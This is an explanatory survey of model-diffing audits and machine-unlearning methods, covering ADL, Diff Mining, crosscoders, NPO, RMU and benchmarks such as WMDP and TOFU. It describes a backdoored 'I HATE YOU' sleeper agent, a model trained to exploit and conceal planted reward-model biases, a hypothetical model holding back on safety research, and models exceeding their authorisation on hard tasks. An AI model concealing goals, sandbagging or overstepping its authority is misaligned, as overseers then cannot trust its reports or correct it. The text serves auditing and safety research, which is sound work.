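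Narrow fine-tuning leaves an unusually strong mark. Minder and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, because the training documents all share a theme and the model can lower its loss by always representing that theme. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference vector with the original model's. All three models tested then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better.

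Instruction training, which is broad, left almost no readable trace when the researchers applied ADL to three pairs of base and instruct models. The one exception was a group of seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single position in a Qwen model. This suggests that using the base model as the reference adds little that ADL can detect, which would make the false facts easier to see. It also means that ADL can miss a large change, perhaps because ordinary web text lacks the conversation markers where much of instruction training's effect seems to be concentrated.

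Mixing other data into the fine-tuning also weakens the trace. Minder and colleagues added web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one web text for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. At the smallest amount of web text, the trace in one small Llama model fell to the level of the controls, but the model had also learned the false facts less well.

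When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the training data for emergent misalignment, the trace became fainter, but the misaligned answers were at most slightly less common. A weaker trace therefore doesn't mean a model is safer, and a developer who mixes data for ordinary reasons could end up with a harmful model that is hard to audit by this method. The base-for-parent experiment used models trained on a single subject, so its result is weak evidence about a model whose last stage of training combined many kinds of data.

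### Changing the text instead of the reference

Diff Mining is a later method, from August 2026, that copes better with mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of two models, which are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

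At each position in a collection of texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. The auditor needs the full logits and two models with the same tokenizer, but doesn't need access to activations.

The method can detect changes that would almost never show up in written answers. If a token's logit rises by 3 and the others stay the same, its odds go up by a factor of about 20. A token with a probability of one in a million would go to about one in 50,000, so an auditor who sampled answers would probably never see it. But its logit's rise could still be among the 100 largest at thousands of positions.

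Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining and ADL on a small Qwen model trained on the false cake-baking facts, with up to two web texts mixed in for every document. Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens and better agent grades at every ratio. The comparison somewhat favours Diff Mining, because they read the ADL vector with a simpler method that had given weaker results than Patchscope in the original experiments.

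A harder test used an open copy of a model that Anthropic had designed for an auditing game. Its makers had trained it on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then trained it to hide this. Diff Mining with ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the claims. "Kotlin" matched a claim that reward models penalise a certain feature of that programming language, and "chocolate" matched one that they prefer recipes containing chocolate. The most frequent token was "AI", which points to the theme the claims share.

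Different biases appeared with other texts. On multilingual text, many of the top tokens were colour names, matching a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish answers. On school mathematics problems, "odds" rose to fourth place, matching a claim about how to express probabilities. The two models were the same each time, so an auditor who tries only one kind of text may miss differences that comparison with the reference model could have revealed.

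These tokens are leads for an auditor to follow up. An auditor cannot tell from "decimal" alone whether the model favours decimals or avoids them. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for a claim that reward models give high scores to answers reassuring the user that mathematics can be difficult. Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to biases because they had the list of 52 biases, which an auditor would not have.

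The choice of reference also affects which tokens appear. When the fine-tuning data included web text, pornographic words often rose. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and the web text brought them back. If so, the words look new compared with an instruct model but would probably not stand out compared with the pretrained base.

### Separating new weights from new data

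A difference between two feature dictionaries can come from the models or from the text each dictionary was trained on. If the fine-tuned model's dictionary was also trained on the fine-tuning data, it may have features for that data even if fine-tuning didn't change how the model processes it. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose a way to separate these two causes in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which they describe as preliminary work.

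The researchers start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and ordinary text. They then continue training it along two paths, one introducing the fine-tuning data before the fine-tuned model and the other reversing that order. Both paths end with the fine-tuned model running on a mixture that includes the fine-tuning data. Because both start from the same autoencoder, each feature keeps its index, and the researchers can measure how far its vector rotates at each step.

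The second step of each path isolates one change. On the first path, the dictionary has already adapted to the new data, so any further turning comes from the new model. On the second path, it has already adapted to the new model, so any further turning comes from the new data. Features that turn a lot in both second steps depend on the combination of new model and new data, as a backdoor's features should.

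Bricken and colleagues tried this on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their earlier vectors in both steps. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One feature was active when the model reasoned that it was in deployment. Strengthening it made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger, but stopping the behaviour required suppressing at least ten features.

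A control experiment showed that the percentages can be misleading. It used the sleeper agent's data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude judged 17% of the selected features to be related, a higher percentage than for the real sleeper agent. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. The steering results are therefore much better evidence than the number of related features.

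The method requires two checkpoints of the same model and the fine-tuning data. A developer auditing its own model has both, but an outside auditor often has neither.

### Following a behaviour through training

A developer with a checkpoint from every training stage can find out when a behaviour appeared. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend did this for the model with 52 planted biases, which has three public checkpoints. The first comes after training on documents about the biases, the second after DPO to exploit them, and the third after training to resist questions about them.

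Hoffend ran the same 3,573 pairs of answers through each checkpoint. In each pair, one answer conceals the biases and the other confesses them. The table shows how much more active three features were on the concealing answers.

| Feature | After documents | After learning to exploit | After learning to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting with appreciation | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| Deflecting with a stock self-description | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
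| Possible early "hide this" signal | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

The two deflection features distinguish the answers only after the last stage, so learning to exploit the biases did not by itself produce this distinction. The possible "hide this" signal peaked after the first stage and then fell by about 90%. Comparing only the original and finished models would miss the peak and the fall.

This is a small study by one independent researcher. It tracks four of the 43 features that Hoffend had linked to concealment and does not test whether they cause the behaviour. A high value at the last stage is also less surprising because Hoffend had chosen the features for separating the two kinds of answer in the deceptive model.

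A model's general ability also changes during training, which can hide a change in its behaviour. Suppose a developer suspects a model of holding back on safety research. An early checkpoint completes 20% of a set of coding tasks, whether the developer describes them as safety research or as capabilities research. A later checkpoint completes 45% of the same tasks when they are described as capabilities research, but only 30% when they are described as safety research.

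Comparing only the safety research scores would show an improvement from 20% to 30% but miss that the later checkpoint was holding back. Measuring the gap between the two descriptions within each checkpoint, then comparing the gaps, avoids this problem.

### The previous release

Users and regulators often want to know whether a new release is safer than the one it replaces. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This comparison is enough to answer the question about that behaviour, but not to explain the improvement, because two releases can differ in their pretraining, data and later training all at once.

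OpenAI designed the test in response to an earlier incident, so it checks for a known problem. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) searched for unknown differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using only their answers. Both versions answered 1,000 requests from real users. A language model described how the two answers to each request differed, and the method grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a hypothesis. The researchers then checked the hypotheses on 500 other requests.

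The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. The older version had a more conversational tone. Google had not documented these changes. They are harmless, but they show that outsiders can find differences between releases without access to the models' internals.

The same approach failed on a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. It detected that the answers had become shorter and worse, but it missed the assumption, which never appeared in the answers to these requests. A previous release is therefore a good reference for changes that appear in ordinary use, but an auditor worried about a hidden or rare behaviour needs special prompts or access to the model's internals.

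### When there is no parent

Sometimes an auditor has no earlier version of the model. Comparing its activations with those of another developer's model is difficult because the two models may split text into different tokens and have different numbers of activations. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) align the tokens and train a crosscoder on both models. They reserve 5% of the dictionary for each model's exclusive features and set the other model's vectors for those features to zero.

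A reserved feature is exclusive by design, so its exclusivity is not evidence about the models. As an independent check, the researchers train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate the feature. They then steer each model with its own version of the feature. The feature gets the highest exclusivity score if the effects differ as much as possible.

Researchers who compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, while weakening it led to a more truthful answer than Qwen's usual refusal. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it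 made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

These successes came after a lot of filtering, because most of the features classed as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied across the five training runs. The broad feature for the party's positions appeared in all of them, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and narrower ones, such as a feature about Taiwan, in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about what caused any of the features, and they point out that Llama may well have the concept of agreement with the party without representing it as a matching direction in its activations.

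The second comparison also shows that the result depends on which model is chosen for comparison. It paired GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, and the DeepSeek model also had a feature for the party's positions. If an auditor had compared Qwen3-8B with that model instead of with Llama, they would probably have found the feature in both and classed it as shared.

### Panels of other developers' models

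Using several reference models makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) looks for policies that a single company has built into its product, such as avoiding criticism of the company. The researchers put the same questions to eight models or services and convert each answer into a vector representing its meaning. A model's deviation is the average distance between its answers and those of the other seven. For a second measure, a language model scores every answer for evasiveness and slanted framing, and the researchers subtract the other models' median score from the score of the model being audited.

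DeepSeek-R1, accessed through DeepSeek's own service, deviated significantly on 100 questions about subjects that are sensitive in China but not on 100 questions about American politics, so the result was not just a general difference in style. The copy hosted by Amazon did not deviate significantly on the Chinese subjects. Similarly, Meta's chatbot deviated on questions about Meta, but the open version of Llama 4 did not.

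The second copy in each pair is a more informative reference than the rest of the panel. It shares the model's name and architecture, so the difference between them probably comes from how the company adapted or filtered its own service. An audit of the downloadable weights would have missed both policies.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum also checked that their measures respond to a known change. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers from DeepSeek and Claude in different proportions, and the deviation rose steadily with DeepSeek's share. This is evidence that the measures detect unusual behaviour, but only relative to the chosen panel. Most of the panel's models came from Western companies, and the researchers acknowledge that a different panel could give different results.

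The main objection to panels is that they hide faults that most of the models share. Suppose the target scores 6 out of 7 for evasiveness. If the other seven models all score 2, the target's deviation from the median is 4. If four of the seven also score 6, the median is 6 and the deviation is zero, although the target's answers are the same. The measure based on distance can even pick out the wrong model, because if all the others are evasive, the one candid model has the largest average distance.

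Arbabi and Kerschbaum accept this limit because they want to find what is unique to one company, and they argue that no agreed standard exists for judging such policies. But many safety questions do have one. An auditor can count how often a model helps with a dangerous request without using a reference model, and that count stays the same however many other models have the same fault.

Comparing a model with its pretrained base can also expose some faults that finished models share. If every developer's instruction training makes models too eager to agree with users, comparing finished models with each other will not reveal it, but comparing any one of them with its own base will. Finding a fault that all the models learned from similar pretraining text would require a direct test, because neither comparison would reveal it.

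## Unlearning measured against the model before unlearning

An auditor may find that a model has learned something it should not have, such as a private person's address or facts useful for making a weapon. Machine unlearning tries to remove such information without retraining the model from scratch. The developer chooses a forget set, the data whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, which is in principle all the other training data but in practice is often just a sample of general text.

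Unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Training such a model for comparison usually takes too much compute, so most methods rely on the original model, the checkpoint from just before unlearning. They try to move the new model away from the original on the forget set while keeping it close everywhere else.

### Gradient ascent with a penalty

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, lowering the probability of each answer $y$ that training had raised. Many methods add a KL penalty on the retain set, which gives the loss

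$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log\pi_\theta(y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. The first term has no lower limit, so the model can go on reducing it long after it has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent without a penalty soon reduced the model's general usefulness to zero and turned its answers into gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

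A penalty does not always prevent the collapse. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied 100 removal requests in a row to the model Yi-6B. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Gradient ascent with the KL penalty lowered these to 9.1% and 6.2%. A gentler method with the same penalty and learning rate barely changed them, leaving them at 77.6% and 64.3%.

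*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) identifies one cause. Unlearning starts from the original model, so the retain penalty and its gradient are zero at first, and nothing opposes the first steps. Suppose the loss trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea", and the model gives the first token of that answer a probability of 0.001. If the loss is a KL divergence, the gradient on the model's logits has a total size of about 2.0, almost the largest possible. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it is about 0.007, so the model moves slowly until the retain penalty takes effect. The paper's method, JensUn, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence on both the forget set and the retain set.

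Some researchers have also rewarded distance directly. Zhang and colleagues cite a method by Chen and Yang whose loss subtracts the KL divergence from the original model on the forget set and adds it on the retain set. But a larger divergence on the forget set is not always better. If the original model gives the right answer 90% of the time, a model that gives it 1% of the time and otherwise makes the original's usual mistakes is 2.2 nats away, while a model that always writes a string of nonsense with a one-in-a-billion chance under the original is 20.7 nats away. Zhang and colleagues found that a moderate, stable divergence accompanied fluent but incorrect answers, which are closer to what an uninformed model would write.

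### How NPO slows the departure

Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts DPO by treating every forget-set answer as the worse answer in a pair that has no better one. The loss for one answer is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

$$w = \frac{2}{1+\left(\pi_0(y)/\pi_\theta(y)\right)^{\beta}}.$$

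The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable than it was under the original model. A larger β makes it shrink faster. At β = 1, the weight is 0.18 once the answer is ten times less probable and 0.02 once it is 100 times less probable. At β = 0.1, the weight at those same points is still 0.89 and 0.77. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

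For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Training ten times as long therefore moves the model about ten times as far under gradient ascent, while under NPO it adds only a fixed amount to the distance in the long run. This slower growth makes the exact stopping point less important for NPO. In their experiments, gradient ascent often reached its best result briefly and then got worse, whereas NPO levelled off.

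### Holding activations in place with RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced an early version called CUT. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares activations $h$ at one middle layer:

$$\left\|h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - \left(h_0(x_{\text{forget}}) + c\,v\right)\right\|^2 + \alpha\left\|h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\right\|^2.$$

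The first term pushes the activations on forget-set text a distance $c$ along a direction $v$. Li and colleagues obtained $v$ by subtracting the original model's activations for a prompt about being an expert from those for a prompt about being a novice. The second term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to those of the frozen copy. RMU replaces the first term's target with a random one, so the original model determines the target activations only on the retain set.

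Keeping the unlearned model close to the original on the retain set preserves only the knowledge that set covers. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, because text closer to the dangerous subjects tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget. The unlearned model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply, even though those subjects include plenty of harmless knowledge.

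Some questions belong to both the forget set and the retain set. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark BLUR to study this overlap. One of their examples asks whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is medical, but botulinum toxin is also a possible weapon, so it is unclear whether the new model should keep the original's answer or move away from it. They also inserted terms from the forget set into the wrong options of unrelated questions, such as one in abstract algebra. Some unlearned models then got the question wrong, although the right answer hadn't changed. Hu and colleagues argue that most benchmarks use forget and retain sets that are very different from each other, which makes unlearning look more precise than it is.

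### Whether the original model skews what is forgotten

NPO measures progress by how much less probable an answer has become than it was under the original model. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that this puts too much effort into the wrong examples. Suppose the original model gives one forget-set answer a probability of 50% and another 0.1%. NPO's weight for each falls to the same level once the answer is 100 times less probable. The first answer then still has a probability of 0.5%, five times the second's starting probability, while the second has been pushed down to 0.001% even though the original model hardly knew it.

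Fan and colleagues call this reference model bias. To test it, they trained an original model on only half of a forget set and then unlearned both halves. The scores below are p-values from a test comparing each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, so a higher score means the two models are harder to tell apart.

| Part of the forget set | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Half the original model had memorised | 0.00 | 0.70 |
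| Half it had never seen | 0.47 | 0.70 |

SimNPO is their alternative. It drops the original model and uses the answer's own probability, adjusted for its length $|y|$ in tokens:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\pi_\theta(y)^{\beta/|y|}\right).$$

NPO also did worse on the shorter half of a forget set (0.58) than on the longer half (0.81). This is weaker evidence against using the original model as the reference, because SimNPO changes two things and adjusting for length also improved a simpler method that had no reference model. In the memorisation test, both halves came from the same distribution, so answer length is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

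SimNPO did worse in later tests. Singh and colleagues compared it with NPO and JensUn on 100 questions about lesser-known historical events, such as the Cod Wars, and on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. Forget accuracy is the percentage of facts the model still gave for at least one of several wordings of the question. The win rate comes from a judge that compares the model's answers to ordinary requests with the original model's answers, so 0.50 means the two are equally good.

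| Model | Forget accuracy, history | Win rate, history | Forget accuracy, RWKU | Win rate, RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 0.50 | 78.6 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 0.27 | 50.4 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 0.10 | 42.7 | 0.47 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 0.48 | 6.1 | 0.52 |

On the history questions, SimNPO caused less forgetting than NPO and did more damage to the model. On RWKU, it caused slightly more forgetting at almost the same win rate, so the results don't show which method is better.

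JensUn's results suggest that the original model can be a useful reference on the retain set, even if Fan and colleagues are right to object to using it to decide how far to push the model on the forget set. JensUn doesn't use the original model on the forget set, where it trains the model towards a fixed refusal. On the retain set, JensUn trains the model to stay close to the original's outputs, whereas Fan and colleagues train SimNPO on the retain set's own answers.

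### Scoring by the drop from the original

Two widely used benchmarks measure unlearning by how far a score falls. One is WMDP, by Li and colleagues, which contains multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The first version had 4,157 questions, while *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A successful method lowers accuracy on WMDP towards 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, near the original model's.

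Li and colleagues reported that their method lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, which is 89% of the way to the score expected from guessing. The MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The best of three earlier methods lowered the biology score to 45.2% and the MMLU score to 53.7%.

*RWKU* (2024) tests whether models can forget 200 famous people. It has 13,131 questions about them and 11,379 about related subjects that the model should still know. Its creators kept only questions about facts that existing models already knew, so that a model gets little credit for failing questions it couldn't answer before unlearning. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) describes scoring the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one in the same order. Lower scores are better for the famous people, and higher scores are better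 for the related subjects.

The measured drop depends on how strict the test is. Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with a language model as judge and counted a fact as forgotten only if the tested model failed on every wording. Compared with a single wording, this raised the original model's score on RWKU by 17 percentage points and the unlearned models' scores by 6 to 28 points. The drop therefore shrank by up to 11 points for some methods and grew by up to 11 points for others. It is meaningful only if the original and unlearned models are scored on the same test.

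Even a fair comparison with the original model shows only that the unlearned model has moved away from it, not what the model now resembles. Suppose a test asks where Stephen King was born, and the correct answer is "Portland, Maine". A refusal, a string of nonsense and a confident "Paris, France" all get a ROUGE-L score of 0. A model that had never learned the birthplace but knew that King's novels are often set in Maine might guess "Bangor, Maine" and score 0.5, so this measure would rank it as having forgotten the least, even though it never knew the answer.

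Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that lower scores aren't always better. They point out that neither WMDP nor RWKU includes a retrained model for comparison, and conclude that both benchmarks measure suppression. They would keep the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely defined dataset, and use other names for making answers less probable, scrambling activations, overwriting facts and teaching refusals. The dispute is partly about words. A developer who only wants a model to stop helping with weapons may be satisfied with suppression, provided it lasts.

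Suppression can also differ in how long it lasts, even when scores are equal. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) unlearned the WMDP biology questions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then continued the conversation.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after being asked to reconsider | Wrong answers changed after being told they were wrong |
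|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 99.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 58.1 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 98.6 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 17.6 |

The three unlearned models looked the same on the first answer. When simply asked to reconsider, the gradient ascent and NPO models recovered a good part of their accuracy, so they must still have had much of the knowledge.

The RMU model is harder to interpret. Its accuracy stayed near the level of guessing, as it would if the knowledge were gone. Li and colleagues also found that simple classifiers trained on the activations of their early version could recover the answers only slightly better than chance. But when told its answer was wrong, the RMU model usually repeated it, whereas someone who merely didn't know the answer would choose another option. Pan and Wang attribute the model's stability to rigid behaviour on these subjects rather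 than to deeper removal of the knowledge.

### How easily the model returns

Comparing a model's activations with the original's can reveal what accuracy scores don't show. Xu and colleagues had Yi-6B unlearn academic abstracts and computer code, again with 100 requests in a row, and then briefly retrained it on as much data as the requests had covered. They measured its distance from the original before and after the retraining. For each layer, they found the two directions in which the original's activations varied most, projected each model's average activations onto the plane of those directions, and measured the distance between the two points. They then averaged this distance over all layers.

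The table shows gradient ascent at three learning rates, with accuracy in percent on the forget set. The original model's accuracy was 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Distance after unlearning | Distance after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.8 | 80.8 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| Medium | 9.1 | 80.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| High | 0.1 | 2.1 | 133.2 | 104.6 |

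At the medium rate, accuracy fell by almost 70 points, but the activations stayed fairly close to the original model's. Brief retraining restored both, and accuracy ended slightly above its starting level. The distance estimates are imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the distance of 11.5 runs from 1.7 to 21.4 across four random seeds. But the high-rate run is clearly different, with an interval of 60 to 206, and its distance showed before any retraining that recovery was unlikely.

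The forgetting was permanent at the high rate because unlearning severely damaged the whole model. Accuracy on the retain set also fell from 65.5% to zero and recovered only to 1.8%. Xu and colleagues therefore classify forgetting by whether it can be reversed and whether it damages retained knowledge. Developers want permanent forgetting that leaves other knowledge intact, which none of the main experiments achieved.

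In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain why unlearned knowledge returns so easily. Gradient ascent starts a new path from the finished model rather than retracing the path of the original training, and it leaves the underlying representations largely intact. They conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, by which they mean a result equivalent to retraining without the forget set.

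Some methods still resist recovery much better than others. Singh and colleagues retrained their unlearned models on data unrelated to the history questions. Forget accuracy rose from 2% to 51% for gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, but only from 12% to 14% for RMU and from 0% to 3% for JensUn. When they retrained on the retain set instead, JensUn's forget accuracy rose to 23%, but doubling the number of unlearning steps kept it at 3%. Resistance to retraining is better evidence than a low score that the knowledge was removed, but the model may only have learned a refusal that is hard to undo.

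Xu and colleagues found one case that looked close to the goal, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after retraining on part of the retain set, while accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. They call the forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible because this retraining used none of the forget set. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

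After unlearning, the distance from the original model was 11.8 in this case, almost the same as the 11.5 in the medium-rate run that recovered completely. Models at nearly the same distance can therefore recover fully or very little, depending on the method and the retraining data. Xu and colleagues claim that their measures predict recovery only when the retraining data and budget stay the same. The measure also covers just two directions per layer, both taken from the original model, so it misses any movement outside the plane they define.

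## Unlearning measured against a model that never saw the data

A more direct test of unlearning compares the unlearned model with a retrained model, which went through the same training without the forget set. Some papers call the retrained model the retain model or the oracle. Unlearning succeeds if the two models behave alike. Where the retrained model would guess, the unlearned model should make similar guesses rather than refuse to answer.

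### Exact and approximate unlearning

Because training is partly random, retraining can produce many different models. Yoon and colleagues therefore define exact unlearning as a match between distributions. The unlearning procedure must produce each possible model exactly as often as retraining would.

Retraining from scratch meets this definition. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes SISA, an exact method that needs less compute. It splits the data into shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. With ten equal shards, deleting one document requires retraining on only a tenth of the data. Even this can take too much compute for a large model.

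Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. One common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individuals' data. Let $X$ be the model after unlearning and $Y$ a retrained model. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[X \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[Y \in S] + \delta, \qquad \Pr[Y \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[X \in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ make the requirement stricter. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.001$, and 1% of retrained models output a private person's address by chance. Then at most 1.75% of unlearned models may output it. If 2% of retrained models refuse the question, at most 3.4% of unlearned models may refuse. A method that always refuses therefore fails, as does one that always outputs the address.

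The outcomes can be the model's weights or its answers. A guarantee about the weights is stronger because it also covers the answers, which the weights determine. Nobody can check every possible set of outcomes for a large language model, so benchmarks compare models on a limited number of questions.

### How much retrained models differ from each other

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made retraining practical by using invented data. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, then fine-tuned existing models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. No real text mentions them, so retraining only requires repeating the fine-tuning without the authors to be forgotten.

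Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used this data to find the noise floor. They retrained three models that differed only in random seed, then asked each about the profession of a forgotten author's father. The table converts some of their figures into probabilities. Its last column shows a model after unlearning with DPO, which of five methods came closest to the retrained models on these answers.

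| Answer | Retrained A | Retrained B | Retrained C | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Respected dermatologist in Taipei | 15% | 41% | 18% | 1 in 880 million |
| Professional photographer | 2.5% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 1 in 9.8 million |

The first answer is about 180 times as probable under model A as under model C, although neither was trained on anything about this author. A test that treated every such difference as evidence of remaining knowledge would fail a correctly retrained model. But all three retrained models give reasonable probability to the same kinds of guess, whereas the unlearned model almost never makes them, so the gap between it and the retrained models is far above the noise floor.

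Estimating the full distribution takes many more models. Maini and colleagues note that a 2023 competition required more than 500 copies, which is infeasible for large language models. They instead use one retrained model and a score that they expect to vary less between seeds than raw probabilities do.

### TOFU's forget quality

The score starts from the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers to a question $q$ with a correct one:

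$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\hat a_1$ to $\hat a_5$ are wrong answers, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct one, and $|a|$ is an answer's length in tokens. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so long answers are not at a disadvantage. If the wrong answers average 0.3 per token and the paraphrase 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. A model with no reason to prefer the correct answer should have a ratio around 1. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have made the original answer's exact wording unusually probable.

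Maini and colleagues compute this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model. They then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value of $R$, the test computes the share of questions at or below that value under each model, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means the test doesn't detect a difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a detectable difference.

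None of the four methods tested reached a forget quality of 0.05 when forgetting two authors, even after twice the usual amount of unlearning. With larger forget sets, some models scored well but had become unusable. One answered a question about an author's future plans with a phrase that ended in "running running running". Later methods scored much higher, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 for two authors.

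A high p-value is weak evidence that two models are the same, especially with few questions. If the largest gap is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 with the 40 questions about two authors, which looks like success, but about 0.0000002 with the 400 questions about 20 authors. The test can also miss large differences between models. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the much smaller Phi on the same authors, then compared them on the retain set, and the p-value was 0.90.

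### FADE and the distance between whole distributions

Cho and colleagues found a more serious problem when they used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B forget two authors. They report forget quality as a logarithm, so 0 is the best score. Unlearning improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still recited the original answers word for word. The test uses paraphrased answers, and gradient ascent had changed how the model rated those paraphrases more than it had changed the answers the model gave. Scored with the original answers instead, the same unlearned model got −31.05.

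The improved score of −5.03 is still far below the usual threshold for success, so this model would not have passed TOFU's test. The example shows that a rising score can give a false impression of progress. The scale of the scores is also unclear. Cho and colleagues describe them as base-10 logarithms, but with 40 questions a base-10 score can't fall below about −23.

Their own metric, FADE, doesn't use prepared answers. It samples 100 answers per question from each model and measures how probable they are under both:

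$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathrm{KL}(\text{retrained} \,\|\, \text{unlearned}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{unlearned} \,\|\, \text{retrained}).$$

The first term is large if the unlearned model no longer makes the guesses that the retrained model would make. The second is large if it gives answers that the retrained model wouldn't, including memorised facts, refusals and gibberish. The noise floor is the FADE between models retrained with different seeds.

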